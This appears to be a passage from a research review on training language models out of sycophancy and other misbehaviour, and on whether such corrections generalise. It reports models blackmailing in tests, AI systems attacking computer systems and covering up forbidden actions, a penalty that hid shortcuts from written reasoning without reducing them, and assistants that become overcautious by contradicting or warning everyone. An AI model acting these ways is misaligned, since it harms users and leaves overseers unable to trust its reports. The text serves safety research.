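In the second row, every training example showed the model behaving well in a situation much like the tests, but after training it still misbehaved about two-thirds as often as before. Choosing the replies with the preference model Anthropic used in its own training worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was bad at identifying the right reply in such situations. A score learned from preferences can therefore be a bad way to choose examples meant to correct behaviour.

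### Teaching the reasons

The advice examples in the last row are the strongest evidence that a correction can carry over to unfamiliar situations. In each example, a user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant explains what it would advise and why. The tests have little in common with these examples except the principles involved, because in the tests the model itself faces the dilemma and can act on it with software tools.

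Kutasov and colleagues wrote these examples with Claude's help, using its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. For each part of the constitution, Claude invented a dilemma, revised it, drafted a reply and rewrote the reply to match the relevant passage. The final rewrite mattered most, and without it the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests.

A broader automated audit tested for kinds of misbehaviour that none of the training examples resembled. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on temptations similar to those in the tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the tests but brought no improvement in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such temptations before release, showed the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved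 much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only supporting evidence.

Training on cases that resemble the test can therefore be worse than ineffective, because the test stops detecting the fault while most of the fault remains. A developer who trained an assistant on questions like those in a sycophancy benchmark could easily get a low sycophancy score and learn nothing about how the assistant would treat the investor in the restaurant.

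Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the principles before any training on conversations, by having them learn to predict documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

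However, that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the principles. Training on users' approval might push the other way. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages exploitation, and a reward for flattery is one example. Their tests of temptation also didn't measure flattery or agreement with false beliefs, so they are only indirectly relevant to sycophancy.

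Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly preferred corrections with explanations to endorsements of a mistake, which is some reason for optimism. If teaching a model to give its reasons also makes users more receptive to its disagreement, training on approval might do less to undo that teaching. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model on users' ratings, one taught the principles beforehand and one not, and compare how quickly each becomes sycophantic.

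What a model learns from a correction may also depend on the character it is playing. Before these corrections, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after later training, models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe. Companies often deploy a model under another name, and campaigns have bots that speak as a candidate. A correction tested only on Claude speaking as Claude could be weaker in those roles.

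### Tests on other models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, more directly tested corrections for sycophancy and nine other faults. They had Claude Opus 4.8 do the research. For one fault at a time, it searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model for about half an hour on a single processor, and used the results on several safety benchmarks to improve its next attempt. Finding a good method took many attempts.

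The best methods substantially reduced the faults and largely preserved general ability. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the search hadn't used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The best automated methods also beat those that 28 experienced people developed for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours each.

Keeping the method with the best score is a form of message testing, so the winner's curse applies. The additional benchmark is an important safeguard, but it can't protect against a fault that none of the benchmarks measure. The title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, those that researchers already know how to measure. Sycophancy fits that description better than spin, since most sycophancy benchmarks test for agreement or flattery and few test for misleading omissions.

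Other evidence on whether a correction works for different models is less encouraging. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had broadly improved a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning that used realistic scenarios and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. It didn't publish the scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) created their own and trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for 100 steps, or about 51,000 replies. The model improved in subjects the training hadn't covered and on general alignment benchmarks. It also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a malicious character.

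Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results when they repeated the training on two other open models. They suggest that these newer models had less room for improvement, and that the synthetic examples weren't good enough to teach them much. The second explanation fits Anthropic's experiments, where rewriting the replies was important. If it is right, a developer can't simply reuse a set of corrective examples that worked on an older model.

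Anthropic's researchers also disagree somewhat about how well such training generalizes. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

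Lindsey's remark is a general judgement, while the evidence from Kutasov and colleagues comes from controlled comparisons, but the two are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, and they warn that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Lindsey's team sees a wider range of failures than any fixed set of tests contains, so the remark is a good reason to test whether the results on blackmail also hold for sycophancy before assuming they do.

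A correction can also change what a model writes about its behaviour more than the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty that made a Google model mention shortcuts less often, without necessarily making it take fewer. Penalising a model for writing that it wants to please the user could similarly remove a useful sign of sycophancy without necessarily making the model less sycophantic. The risk grows as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity.

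### When a model disagrees too much

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive applies only when the user is wrong. A developer who can detect agreement but cannot reliably tell which beliefs are false may be tempted to penalise all agreement. Suppose users are right in 80 of 100 conversations. The assistant at first contradicts 5% of the users who are right and agrees with 30% of those who are wrong. The developer then subtracts one point from every agreeing reply, with β equal to 1.

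| Mistakes in 100 conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting a user who is right | 4 | 10 |
| Agreeing with a user who is wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 13 |

A benchmark of only mistaken users would show that the penalty had halved the problem, even though the assistant had become less accurate for users as a whole. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that most agreement is deserved, so overcorrection is a realistic danger.

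Developers can catch this by testing for both kinds of mistake. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark of challenged answers that separates models that abandon a correct answer from those that abandon a wrong one. They focus on the first, since changing a wrong answer to a right one isn't clearly a fault. But a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on the first measure, and only the second would show that it also kept its wrong answers.

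Another of their benchmarks includes 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts, in which the second post retells the first from the other person's point of view. A model counts as sycophantic if it absolves both narrators. The same pairs could reveal an overcorrected model, which would condemn both. This kind of test is particularly useful for personal advice, because the developer can see that a model's verdict depends on who is asking without knowing who was right.

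Contradicting people is also a poor substitute for being accurate. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, the most helpful chatbot ignored people's guesses when it chose its examples, rather than picking examples to confirm or contradict them.

An assistant can also become too cautious. In Liang and colleagues' shopping task, an assistant that talked every customer out of buying would have a utility of 0, which is better than the −0.16 of the assistant trained on immediate feedback. Avoiding harm alone could therefore look like progress. The hindsight version reached 0.43, which required helping people find products that suited them. A test of investment advice should likewise include some sound investments, so that an assistant can't pass by warning everyone.

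Even well-founded disagreement can fail if people resent it. Anderson and colleagues warn that heavy-handed guidance provokes resistance, and propose that users choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" would carry out requests, a "collaborator" would work through problems with the user, and a "coach" would challenge the user when it mattered. The assistant would have to justify its objections, for example by citing the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

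Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one mode designed for users' long-term well-being, which people could choose to turn on. This would make it clearer when criticism is welcome, but they don't test the idea. An investor who is already sure that a restaurant will succeed may not turn the mode on, so the default assistant would still need to mention the risk.
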